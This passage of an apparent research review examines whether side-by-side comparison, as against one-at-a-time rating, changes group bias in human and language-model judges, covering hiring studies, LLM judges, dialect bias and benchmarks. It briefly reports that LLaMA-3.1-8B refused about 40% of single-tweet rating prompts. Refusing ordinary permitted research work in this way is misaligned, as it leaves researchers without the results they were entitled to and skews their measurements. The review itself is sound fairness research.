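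No one appears to have published a direct replication. Research on hiring also shows that the direction of bias varies widely between studies. In an experiment by the economist Katherine Coffman and others (described in Quartz's *Why employers favor men*), employers who knew candidates' gender hired women 43% of the time. Employers also avoided people born in even-numbered months when those people belonged to the lower-performing group, so Coffman concluded that they were using group averages and were not prejudiced against women. *Preference-based hiring decisions and incentives* (Gioia and Immordino, 2023) repeated the experiment and also found discrimination against women described only as members of a low-performing group, but did not find it when the women were identified as women.

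University scientists have favoured women both when choosing between candidates and when rating one at a time. *Yet More Academic Hiring*, a blog post, quotes the abstract of a study in which faculty preferred women to men by two to one when choosing among hypothetical candidates. *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers involved, reports that three large replications of an earlier study all found bias against men. Scientists in the earlier study had rated a single applicant for a laboratory job and favoured men. Anyone who compares a rating study from one population with a choice study from another could easily mistake a difference between the evaluators for an effect of format.

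### When only identity differs

The best evidence on people contradicts the prediction that comparing increases group bias when candidates differ only in identity. That prediction follows from a simple rule these findings seem to suggest, that comparing gives more weight to whatever visibly differs. The same rule predicts that comparing reduces group bias when candidates differ in merit.

Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, point out that most earlier experiments used options that differed in two attributes. When the experienced programmer overtakes the one with better grades, experience may have gained weight, grades may have lost it, or both. Li and Hsee therefore used options that differed in a single attribute. They argue that the attribute's effect depends on whether people can evaluate it without a comparison and whether people believe they should base their decision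 on it, which Li and Hsee call justifiability.

Comparing candidates should increase the weight people give to the number of programs each has written, which is a good reason to hire someone but hard to judge alone. It should reduce the weight they give to membership of a minority that faces discrimination, which is easy to recognise alone but a poor reason to reject someone. Four experiments, including one in a real-life setting, supported both predictions. Comparing makes it obvious when identity is the only difference between candidates, so people who think identity should not count can correct for it.

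This correction is easiest when people can treat the candidates as equal. In *Breaking ties*, Chan, Rai and Wang examined what happens when they can't. In May 2024, 451 people in the United States answered short counting, word and arithmetic questions. Then 150 of them acted as employers and ranked four groups (men and women, with and without college degrees) by hiring preference, without ties. Their pay depended on how well a worker from a highly ranked group had done. Another 149 ranked the same groups by how well they thought each had performed, with ties allowed.

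Men and women with degrees had performed about equally well, and most people who could declare a tie between them did so. Each lead below is the percentage-point difference between how often each gender ranked first. When ties were allowed, the lead includes only cases where only one gender ranked first.

| Task | Lead in expected performance, ties allowed | Lead in hiring, ties forbidden |
|---|---|---|
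| Arithmetic | men by 11 | men by 19 |
| Words | women by 13 | women by 32 |
| Counting and decoding | women by 5 | women by 12 |

If people who saw the groups as equal had hired at random, the two columns would be about the same. The excess in hiring was significant for words, borderline for arithmetic (p = 0.055), and not significant for counting and decoding. Chan and colleagues conclude that people broke ties in line with gender stereotypes, though they found no biased tie-breaking in arithmetic among men and women without degrees.

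Both sets of people considered all four groups together, so seeing the groups side by side does not explain the difference. A slight, constant bias could produce it when ties are forbidden. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tie rule, because different people took part and answered different questions. Someone who expects men and women to perform equally well may still prefer to hire one of them for another reason.

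Together, the experiments suggest that the effect of comparing on group bias depends on how the candidates differ and whether people must choose between them, though this is an inference that no single study has tested. Comparing draws attention to whatever differs. If merit differs, people have a defensible reason to choose, and group bias should fall. If only identity differs, bias should also fall when people can treat the candidates as equal and regard identity as a bad reason to favor one. If they must pick one, even a slight group preference can decide the outcome.

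An experiment could test this by showing people pairs of candidates who differ either in identity alone or in both identity and merit. Some people would rate the candidates one at a time, some would rate both on the same page using the same scale, and others would have to choose one. The rule would be wrong if, when merit differed, the gap between groups were as large in joint ratings as in separate ones. It would also be wrong if people who disapproved of using identity rated matched candidates further apart when they saw them together than when they saw them separately. The claim about forced choice would be wrong if people split their choices evenly between matched candidates whom they had consistently rated differently on the same standard.

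The correction may also fail when candidates or texts differ in many ways. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that selection criteria can disadvantage a group while looking neutral. An employer choosing between a man with more experience and a woman with a better degree can justify either choice without mentioning gender. Annotators choosing between stories written under different identities can likewise point to the style or the plot.

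### Rating and comparing the same items

Studies of annotators usually don't examine race or gender, but some separate the effect of the format from differences between people and items. In Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. The same experts also compared pairs of paintings on those qualities, with ties allowed.

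The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them one at a time. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. They checked this because each expert had rated a painting once per quality but compared it with about 24 others, and the extra data might have accounted for part of the advantage.

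The comparisons were also somewhat better at separating paintings of different quality. Zhao and colleagues took groups of three paintings, one from each of the high, middle and low tiers that the experts had agreed on in discussion. Rankings from comparisons put the three in the right order 92% of the time, against 86% for ratings. With 50 paintings in a category and only five possible scores, many paintings shared a score. But the comparisons alone could not show how good a painting was, so Zhao and colleagues set the scale using ratings on which the experts closely agreed.

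Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, report a smaller benefit. They recruited 130 people to judge videos of a computer-generated figure gesturing as it spoke. Each person rated the videos from 1 to 5 for how human-like the movements were, and also compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The ratings came first in half of the design and the comparisons in the other half, to guard against practice effects. The two methods ordered the videos similarly. Comparing was slightly faster and produced better agreement, and Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend it for small studies.

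The same person can reach different verdicts in the two formats. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which annotators' ratings and rankings conflicted on a substantial share of items. Higher agreement between annotators does not show which verdict is right or which format is fairer. If five annotators share a stereotype, a format that brings it out more reliably will increase both their agreement and the disparity.

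Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) study bias using simulated annotators in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*. Each annotator sees an item as a list of features and gives each feature a weight. For a comment that might be toxic, the features could include swearing and the author's apparent ethnicity. The annotators are biased if, on average, they give weight to a feature that should have none. They either label each comment as toxic or not, with the majority deciding, or pick the more toxic of two comments. In the simulations, majority voting tended to inflate the bias. Pairwise comparison was less prone to inflate it but did not remove the existing bias.

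A small example shows how voting can do this. Suppose 55% of annotators would call a comment toxic if its author seemed to belong to one ethnic group, and 45% would if the author seemed to belong to another. A panel of five, deciding by majority, would call the comment toxic 59% of the time for the first group and 41% for the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 19. This amplification comes from pooling yes/no verdicts on single items, without any comparison.

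The simulation assumes that annotators perceive a comment the same way whether they see it alone or beside another. It can therefore show how each method passes on an existing bias, but not whether seeing two comments together would change that bias. Testing this would require real annotators to rate and compare the same comments, with only the author's apparent identity varied.

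## GPT-4 and human annotators choosing between texts written under different identities

A proper comparison of GPT-4 with human annotators would have both rate the same texts one at a time and then compare them side by side. No published study appears to have done all of this. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) credits *The Comparative Trap* (2024) with experiments in which GPT-4 and human annotators judged some groups more harshly in pairwise comparisons. But the figures that *The Comparative Trap* gives for the two formats measure accuracy, not how social groups were judged, so they don't support that description. On one set of test items, GPT-4o-mini was right 76% of the time when it judged answers separately and 61% when it compared them. On another set, it did slightly better when comparing (66% against 62%).

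Several other studies contain parts of the experiment. The earliest had GPT-4 and people choose between texts, but asked neither to rate them.

### Picking the best text

Kumar and colleagues had three models (GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Mistral's Mixtral) write texts for 12 creative tasks, including very short stories, haiku, puzzles and dance scripts. Each task had 30 themes, such as friends, money and ghosts, for a total of 360 prompts. The models answered every prompt again under each of eight identities: white, black and Asian; man, woman and non-binary; straight and queer. The instructions told the models not to emphasise the identity.

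Each model also acted as a judge. It received, for example, the unlabeled haiku about stars written under white, black and Asian identities, and a rubric with criteria such as seasonal reference and imagery. It had to choose exactly one of the three texts, or one of two for sexual orientation.

Kumar and colleagues summarise the choices in an Affinity Bias Score, which is the standard deviation of the shares that the identities won:

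ABS = √[ (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² ]

Here n is the number of identities, pᵢ is the share of choices that went to identity i, and p̄ is the average share. In their example, a judge picks the man's text 70% of the time, the woman's 20% and the non-binary person's 10%. The average share is 0.333, so the deviations are 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233. Their squares average 0.069, and the square root of that is 0.262. A 40/30/30 split gives 0.047, and an even split gives 0. A judge that always picks the same identity scores 0.471 with three options and 0.5 with two.

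| Judge | Race | Gender | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.203 (white) | 0.171 (man) | 0.190 (straight) |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.133 (black) | 0.061 (woman) | 0.155 (queer) |
| Mixtral | 0.082 (black) | 0.059 (non-binary) | 0.002 (straight) |

The identity in brackets is the one each judge picked most often. All three of GPT-4's scores were statistically significant, as were LLaMA-2's scores for race and orientation and Mixtral's score for race.

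With two identities, the score is the distance from an even split, so GPT-4's 0.190 means it chose the straight version about 69% of the time. With three identities, different splits can give the same score. GPT-4's 0.203 for race is compatible with any share for the white version from about 48% to 62%, depending on how GPT-4 split its remaining choices between the other two versions.

Even a judge that chose at random would not score exactly zero. For N random choices among three options, the typical score is √(2/(9N)), or about 0.47/√N. That gives about 0.07 for 50 choices and 0.025 for 360, the number of task and theme combinations. GPT-4's scores are far above 0.025. Mixtral's 0.059 for gender is also above it, although Kumar and colleagues did not find it significant. The formula assumes independent choices, but a judge that chooses one identity's haiku on one theme may well choose that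 identity's haiku on others, which would raise the score that chance can produce.

### What GPT-4 may have been responding to

GPT-4 clearly did not choose at random, but the texts were not matched items. Some reveal the identity they were written under, while others contain no sign of it. A haiku written under the queer identity mentions "queer light dance", and a riddle written under the black identity has a ruler whose "skin is not fair".

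The results for individual tasks suggest that content mattered. Mixtral favoured haiku written under the Asian identity, which Kumar and colleagues link to the form's Japanese origins. For the very short stories, all three judges often picked stories written under the black identity at least as frequently as those written under the white identity. A general preference for one race would not produce this pattern.

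GPT-4 may also have favoured texts that resembled its default writing. Kumar and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each text was to what the same model wrote without an identity instruction. GPT-4's default texts were closest to its white, man and straight versions, the same identities it favoured as a judge. This explanation fits LLaMA-2 less well, because its default texts were closest to the man and straight versions, but as a judge it favoured woman and queer.

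Position bias may also explain these preferences. Kumar and colleagues list the identities in the same order throughout (white, black, Asian; man, woman, non-binary; straight, queer), their example judging prompt appears to use that order, and they do not report shuffling the texts. If the order was fixed, GPT-4 favoured the first identity on all three lists and LLaMA-2 favoured the second. Position alone could then explain much of both models' preferences. It would not easily explain why those preferences changed from task to task, unless the effect of position changed too.

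Kumar and colleagues report no absolute ratings that could be used to predict GPT-4's choices, so their study cannot show whether asking GPT-4 to choose between texts made any of these preferences larger.

### Three annotators and 50 stories

Three graduates in natural language processing, all with a strong background in linguistics, also judged a random sample of 50 items from the very short story task. Their choices resembled the models' on race but differed on the other identities. The annotators tended to prefer the straight version, while the models tended to choose the queer one. Two of the three annotators leaned towards the man's version, while the models strongly preferred the non-binary one.

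The annotators agreed about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.04 for race, −0.05 for gender and −0.01 for orientation. One annotator's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting another's, as one would expect if the annotators had different tastes or the stories were about equally good. They could still have shared a preference, since kappa would also be close to zero if each of the three independently picked the man's story 60% of the time.

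The sample is also too small to say much about any one annotator. Someone who picked at random among three stories 50 times would often choose a given identity anywhere from 20% to 46% of the time. The contrast between people and models on gender and orientation may be real, but establishing it would take many more stories and annotators.

Across all 12 tasks, GPT-4 favoured texts written under the identities "man" and "straight", but in this sample the models preferred "non-binary" and "queer". A developer who used the overall scores to predict GPT-4's preferences for stories would have got the direction wrong.

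### Comparing a reply with a neutral version

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, tested a larger set of identities against a neutral baseline. They wrote prompts for 100 social situations in which one person, Blake, replies to another, Alex. Five models wrote Blake's reply, first with no identities, as the baseline, and then with identities for both people, covering race, gender, age, religion, politics, disability, nationality and appearance. GPT-4o mini then compared each reply with the baseline for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a draw as half a win.

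A win rate of 50% means that adding identities made no difference on average. When GPT-4o mini judged its own replies, those with a disability identity won 61% of the time and those with a description of someone's looks won 45%. Across all five writers, win rates within each category were lowest when Blake was male, conservative, atheist or "ugly-looking". The result for men is the opposite of GPT-4's preference in the creative tasks, but the judges and texts were different, so both findings can be correct. Neither supports a general claim that OpenAI's models favour men's writing.

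A low win rate may also reflect worse writing. When Blake was old and Alex was young, one model began replies with "honey" and "kid", and the judge preferred the neutral versions. In that case the bias is mostly in the writing, and the judge is responding to it. The win rate combines the writer's stereotypes with any prejudice of the judge, and only matched items could separate the two.

Tan and Lee compared GPT-4o mini's judgments with those of three student volunteers on 100 of the pairs. Agreement among the three annotators was 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa. Their individual agreement with GPT-4o mini, measured by Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two raters), was 0.53, 0.29 and 0.52, averaging 0.45. These values are much higher than those for the short stories, and they suggest that the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

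In a second stage, the annotators saw the judge's verdict and reasoning and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1, but this is weaker support because a fluent explanation can persuade someone who would have chosen differently. When an annotator's choice had differed from the judge's, the average was 2.9, close to neutral.

Tan and Lee do not break the agreement down by identity, so the disagreements could be spread evenly or concentrated on a few groups. The annotators read descriptions that stated each person's identity, such as "Blake is a african who is compassionate", so any stereotype they shared with GPT-4 would have raised the agreement.

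Chance could account for part of another finding, that win rates differed more between identities when one person had power over the other. For replies written by GPT-4o mini, the standard deviation of the win rates rose from 0.052 to 0.080. Each win rate is an average over only 50 situations, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07 if every comparison were independent and had a clear winner. The actual variation due to chance is probably lower, because some comparisons were draws and all the identities shared the same situations, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

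### Replies to people with different identities

In some studies, the identity belongs to the person who receives the text. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) varies the user's name in open-ended chats and uses a language model to help assess the responses for bias. The study uses this judge to measure how the chatbot treats its users.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design with both formats. Cloned voices asked the same 40 questions in six English accents, with a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice for each accent. Three speech models produced 2,880 replies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the written replies with no information about the speaker.

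When GPT-4 rated each reply alone from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, the speaker's accent made no significant difference to its scores (p = 0.33). Many of the scores were 3, so small differences could easily have been missed. The researchers then had GPT-4 compare replies for pairs of accents, in both orders, and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. Replies to Eastern European speakers won 142 comparisons and lost 192 (p = 0.007), a win rate of 32% including ties and 43% excluding them.

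The evidence that only comparison could reveal this gap is fairly weak. The comparisons covered only some of the situations, which the researchers chose partly by how much bias the single ratings had shown. The Eastern European accent also fared worst of the six, and multiplying the p-value by six to allow for that raises it to about 0.04. Nor did the gap grow when the judge saw more replies side by side. When it picked the best and worst from the replies for all six accents at once, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

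Eighteen people did a similar task, choosing the most and least helpful of four replies. They ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese speakers significantly below those to US speakers. In the 44 sets that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues could match, the people and Gemini agreed on the least helpful reply 61% of the time and on the most helpful 52%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that Gemini detects the direction of the disparity but underestimates its size.

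Neither the people nor the judge knew the speakers' accents, so their choices reflect differences in the replies rather than prejudice against the speakers. A format that reveals larger gaps may be better for detecting these differences. However, the people never rated the replies one at a time, so we don't know whether the gap would have been as faint in their ratings as it was in Gemini's.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) had people and models rate jokes one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both rated jokes by privileged speakers about marginalised listeners as more socially sensitive. The gap was 0.58 points for the human annotators, 0.87 for Llama-3-70B and 1.11 for GPT-4o. The extra caution may be reasonable, since the same joke can mean something different when the roles change. But GPT-4o's gap was almost twice as large as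 the annotators', which shows that a model's ratings can depend strongly on identity even without a side-by-side comparison.

### The same tweets alone and side by side

Kondapally and colleagues come closest to the missing experiment for models, though they tested no human raters. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), each with a Standard American English (SAE) version that paid annotators had written to keep the same meaning. For example, "He up stairs right now" became "He is upstairs right now". DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3.1-8B and a model they call GPT-4.0-mini scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

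The models scored each version of a tweet in a separate prompt, then scored both versions in one prompt. They used the same kind of score each time, so the scale cannot explain a difference between the formats.

When the models were shown one tweet at a time, they gave the SAE versions better scores on nearly every trait, though many of the gaps were small. Most of the gaps grew when the models were shown both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average Cohen's d rose by 52%. This version of Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, so it can't be compared with the d from Rozado's hiring experiment. In the side-by-side prompts, DeepSeek-V3 gave the SAE tweets an average of 3.3 for articulation and the AAVE tweets 1.8. GPT-4.0-mini's gaps also widened on most traits but stayed smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. It gave the SAE tweets an average of 3.5 for articulation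 and 3.1 for intelligence, and the AAVE tweets 2.9 and 2.8.

Kondapally and colleagues suggest that seeing the tweets together makes subtle differences stand out more. They also note that models treat traits such as politeness and rudeness as opposites, so a slight preference on one can affect the choice on the other.

The result is good evidence of a judgment effect, but the prompts differed in more than the number of tweets. The single-tweet prompt asked for scores of the content, while the side-by-side prompt asked for scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have encouraged the models to judge the writers. Kondapally and colleagues do not report swapping the order of the tweets. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused about 40% of the single-tweet prompts and 11% of the pairs, so its results in the two formats come from different sets of tweets. In tests of other LLaMA models, side-by-side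 comparison did not consistently widen the gaps unless the prompt named the dialects.

Naming the dialects also increased the side-by-side gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. From Li and Hsee's work on people, one would expect the opposite, since an explicit label should make it easier to recognise that group membership is a poor reason for a low score. However, the tweets also differed in spelling and grammar, so the models had more than the label to judge. Those differences could justify a lower score for articulation under some definitions, but they hardly justify a higher score for laziness.

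The researchers then tried to remove the bias by training LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version when rating it on its own. This reduced Cohen's d for six of the twelve traits in single ratings, but in side-by-side ratings it reduced d for four traits and increased it for the other eight. A developer who tested the trained model only on single tweets could have missed most of those increases.

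## The same models asked about people one at a time and side by side

Kondapally and colleagues could ask the same question about tweets in both formats. Researchers who study decisions about people, such as whom to hire or promote, have mostly changed the question along with the format, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Sorting words and handing out roles

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked why GPT-4 did so well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question about two people gave too little information for an answer, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. The researchers suspected that the tests were too direct, so they borrowed an idea from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories.

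Their version for language models uses the sorting itself instead of the speed. The prompt lists words such as "wedding", "children", "office" and "salary", and tells the model to write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words about home) + (share of Ben's words about work) − 1

If Julia gets five home words and two work words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even mix gives 0, and giving Julia all the home words and Ben all the work words gives 1.

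Bai and colleagues gave the test to eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Meta's Llama, with word lists for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the main run, GPT-4 averaged 0.39 and the eight models together averaged 0.24. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words. It put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

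The race results depend heavily on the labels. In the same run, the average score was 0.71 for the words "black" and "white" but −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for typically Black and White surnames. English often uses "black" for gloomy or bad things that have nothing to do with race, and those uses may account for part of the higher score.

The word test forces a choice, because the model must put exactly one of the two names after "wedding". A second test, the relative decision test, also forces a choice. The model writes short profiles of two people and then gives each of them a role. For example, it might describe Julia and Ben as a married couple, then decide which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral.

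Most of the decisions followed stereotypes, though less consistently than the word lists did. In one version of the test, with 50 decisions per model and stereotype, the average score was 0.64. It was highest for hiring, where the models gave the lower-status job to the Black candidate about 85% of the time. Some groups did better than the stereotype would suggest. For instance, when one twin had to write about a pleasant theme and the other about an unpleasant one, the models more often gave the pleasant theme to the gay twin.

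Assigning roles differs from choosing the better candidate because both people get a role. The model has to give them different roles even if it considers them equally suited to both. It also writes the profiles, so a stereotype can enter before the decision. In one example, GPT-4 made Jason the head of a project and Sandra the supporter, citing her "submissive and obedient qualities" from the profile it had written. As with the stories in Kumar and colleagues' study, differences in the text may have led to the decision.

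### Removing the second person

GPT-4's answers look very different when it is asked about one person at a time. In the supporting information, Bai and colleagues report its answers to 70 yes/no decisions in which a yes would benefit the person. GPT-4 said yes for 90.3% of women and 89.5% of men when the prompt stated their gender, and for 88.6% and 88.9% when only a name indicated it. The rates for Black and White people were 90.8% and 89.2%. The 70 scenarios came from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* and cover different subjects from the role decisions, so the contrast could come from the subject matter as much as from the format.

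In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the same subjects one at a time. Each prompt asked for a profile of one person, such as Ben or Julia, and then whether that person should lead a particular workshop, yes or no. Separate prompts paired each person with the home workshop and the career workshop. Averaged over the 21 stereotypes, GPT-4 approved the favourable role 97% of the time for members of the marginalised group and 93% for the others. For the unfavourable role, the rates were 85% and 59%. They conclude that relative decisions reveal more bias than absolute ones.

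The single decisions still differed widely by gender. GPT-4 approved a man as leader every time but a woman only 75% of the time. It approved online science classes for 91% of the women but only 18% of the men.

These yes rates allow a rough test for a scale effect. Suppose GPT-4 chooses between the two ways of dividing the roles in proportion to how often it would approve both halves of each. It approved Ben for career and Julia for home every time. It approved Ben for home 69% of the time and Julia for career 94% of the time, which multiply to 65%. GPT-4 should then choose the stereotypical division 1/(1 + 0.65), or 61%, of the time.

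| Stereotypical division of roles | Predicted from single decisions | Observed, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Man leads career workshop, woman leads home workshop | 61% | 68% (55–81%) |
| Man is the leader, woman is the supporter | 59% | 70% (57–83%) |
| White candidate gets the higher-status job, Black candidate the lower | 51% | 80% (69–91%) |

A scale effect could explain most or all of the result for the two gender stereotypes, but it does not explain the hiring result, at least under this simple rule. However, GPT-4 approved nearly every candidate for every job when asked about them one at a time, and such a high approval rate can hide a strong preference. In the eight-model run, Bai and colleagues also signalled ethnicity by giving candidates, for example, a strong English or a strong African accent, which may suggest a recent immigrant as well as a race.

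The experiment also changed more than the format. GPT-4 answered yes or no about one role in one version and divided two roles between two people in the other. Before each yes-or-no decision, the prompt also had GPT-4 do the word test with both names, so a prompt about Ben still mentioned Julia. This could have made the two formats more alike.

### Choosing who gets the job, the loan or the blame

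Models sometimes favour the traditionally disadvantaged group when they compare people. In Rozado's hiring experiment, they favoured women when choosing between CVs but hardly at all when rating CVs one at a time. Because the models made a choice in one format and gave a rating in the other, a scale effect may explain part of the difference.

Rozado (2026) extended the pairwise half of that experiment to 24 kinds of decision in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Twenty models chose between two people using documents such as medical reports, rental applications and performance reviews. Being chosen meant gaining something in 12 scenarios, such as a mortgage or a promotion, and losing something in the other 12, such as a job or a home. Rozado again swapped the labels within each pair, this time for ethnicity as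 well as gender.

When being chosen was good for the person, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. Women's lead was significant in every scenario except the two medical ones, an organ transplant and a triage decision. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender and left only the names, the women's share fell to 54.1%. When being chosen was bad, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. Among these scenarios, the difference was significant only in a relationship dispute, where the models blamed the man more often.

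Differences by ethnicity were tiny or absent. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose White people slightly less often than Black, Asian or Hispanic people, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity, and no model showed a significant difference in the unfavourable scenarios. The order of the two people in the prompt affected the models' choices far more than ethnicity did.

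Rozado did not ask for single ratings in these experiments, so the results can't show whether comparing made the gender gap larger. A rating gap of about 0.23 standard deviations would be enough to produce 56.4% wins under Thurstone's formula. But a side-by-side choice does not automatically produce a disparity. The models had to choose one person in every scenario, yet they treated ethnic groups almost equally and had a clear gender preference only when the outcome was good.

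This appears to conflict with the hiring result in Bai and colleagues' study, which used different models and a different task. Rozado's models compared two different documents, which usually gave them a basis for choosing one person. Bai and colleagues' models had only the profiles they had just written, and had to match two people to two jobs of unequal status.

The question can also change the direction of a disparity. Nghiem and colleagues (2024), in *"You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin"*, found that the same models favoured women's names when choosing among candidates but recommended lower salaries for women when given one candidate at a time. A scale effect would not ordinarily reverse a preference, but the two tasks also asked different questions, and a model could favour women in hiring while reproducing women's lower pay in its training data. Keita and colleagues' salary estimates, which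 also favoured men, came from single résumés too. To find out whether the format matters, a researcher would have to ask for two candidates' salaries in one prompt.

### Existing benchmarks in two forms

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, kept the subject matter much more constant. They rewrote nine existing benchmarks, mostly tests of social bias, in two forms. In the isolated form, a model answers a yes/no question about one person or sentence, and in the comparative form it must choose between two, labelled A and B. They tested 19 models whose weights anyone can download, and focused on ten. They ran every prompt 25 times on each model, by default with step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and presented the comparative pairs in both orders.

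One scenario describes a patient with kidney disease who has a well-matched donor and has quit smoking. The comparative prompt presents two such patients, one male and one female, and asks which should have priority for the transplant. The isolated prompt mentions only one of them and asks whether he or she should have priority. The medical details are the same for both patients, so they differ only in gender.

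Marcuzzi and colleagues measure disparities with what they call the parity gap. In the comparative form, it is one group's share of the choices minus the other's. A gap of 77 points means that the model chose one group about 89% of the time. In the isolated form, it is

(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of yes answers for the two groups. The table gives the size of the gender gap in points for three of the models, first in isolation and then in comparison. Llama is from Meta, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Qwen from Alibaba.

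| Benchmark and type of question | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: is this sentence odd? | 45 → 61 | 38 → 65 | 23 → 57 |
| RedditBias: is this sentence from Reddit odd? | 13 → 75 | 6 → 77 | 12 → 69 |
| BBQ: was it the man or the woman who was the secretary? | 2 → 26 | 1 → 23 | 2 → 34 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should get the benefit? | 1 → 77 | 2 → 10 | 1 → 3 |
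| DecodingTrust: who is likely to have written this insult? | 22 → 95 | 100 → 85 | 80 → 88 |

On the first three benchmarks, the models leaned towards stereotypes. For example, they judged a sentence about a schoolboy playing with dolls odder than one about a schoolboy playing football. They favoured women when handing out benefits and overwhelmingly attributed insults to men. Across the ten main models and five benchmarks, the gender gap was significantly wider in the comparative form in 46 of 50 cases. But the size of the gap varied greatly. Llama-3.1-70B gave nearly nine in ten benefits to women, while Qwen3.6-35B divided them almost evenly.

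Comparing people side by side did not always widen the racial gap. When asked who had written an insult, eight of the ten models had a larger racial gap when they judged people one at a time. In that format, they were more inclined to attribute the insults to White people.

The format rarely made a significant difference when the text contained the answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this with BBQ questions whose context gives the answer, sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers, and general knowledge questions. On BBQ, the remaining bias towards stereotypes was at most 5 points in both the isolated and comparative formats.

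### How much of the gap the scale could produce

Among the studies of people, the one by Marcuzzi and colleagues comes closest to varying only the format, but the model still answers yes or no in one format and chooses between people in the other. Their formula for the one-at-a-time format also makes a scale effect likely, because it gives a small number whenever a model says yes to almost everyone.

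A model that says yes whenever its impression of an item exceeds a fixed threshold could say yes to one version of a sentence 99% of the time and to the other 76% of the time. Its isolated gap, the difference between these rates divided by their sum, is 0.23/1.75, or 13 points. In Thurstone's model, the two rates correspond to impressions 1.62 noise units apart. If the same model has to choose between the versions, it should pick the first Φ(1.62/√2) = 87% of the time, a gap of 75 points. Llama-3.1-70B has the same two gaps on RedditBias. Its real yes rates may have been quite different, and averaging over many sentences complicates the calculation. But a rise from 13 to 75 points does not in itself show that seeing both sentences changed the model's impression of either.

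When yes answers are rare, the formula has the opposite effect. If a model gives one yes in 25 answers for a White person and none for a Black person, the isolated gap for that item is 100 points. This may partly explain why the racial gap for insults was so often larger in isolation, since a model that treats the question as improper would rarely answer yes.

A researcher who had the yes rates for each item could test properly for a scale effect. Having the models score the sentences for oddness, both one at a time and in pairs, would avoid the conversion.

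### Reasoning first

Most of the gaps in the comparative form shrank when Marcuzzi and colleagues told the models to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Llama-3.1-70B's gap in favor of women when distributing benefits fell from 77 points to 24, and the RedditBias gap of one model based on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82 points to 5. In the isolated form, reasoning made little difference on most benchmarks. Reasoning made the choices of three smaller models more stable across 54 wordings of the prompt.

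Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that reasoning reinforces bias and helps models rationalise a skewed preference. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that reasoning mainly makes the models' judgments less noisy. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were much less spread out after it had reasoned, and with less noise, a constant preference determines the outcome more often. This would produce both the larger gaps and the greater stability, even if no model valued one group more highly than before.

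The immediate answers may look fairer than they are, because position bias pulls the gap, averaged over both orders, towards zero. Marcuzzi and colleagues also allowed only five tokens (short pieces of text) for an immediate answer and counted an item as evenly split if the model never gave a usable one, which pulls the gap towards zero too. When gpt-oss-120b answered without reasoning, its gender gap was within 3 points of zero on all five benchmarks. This model normally reasons before it answers, so it would be useful to know how often it replied in the required form.

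The pattern had exceptions. On the racial sentences from RedditBias, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a gap of 48 points after reasoning and 56 points without it, in the opposite direction. Without reasoning, it more often picked the stereotypical sentence as the odd one.

### Allowing the model not to answer

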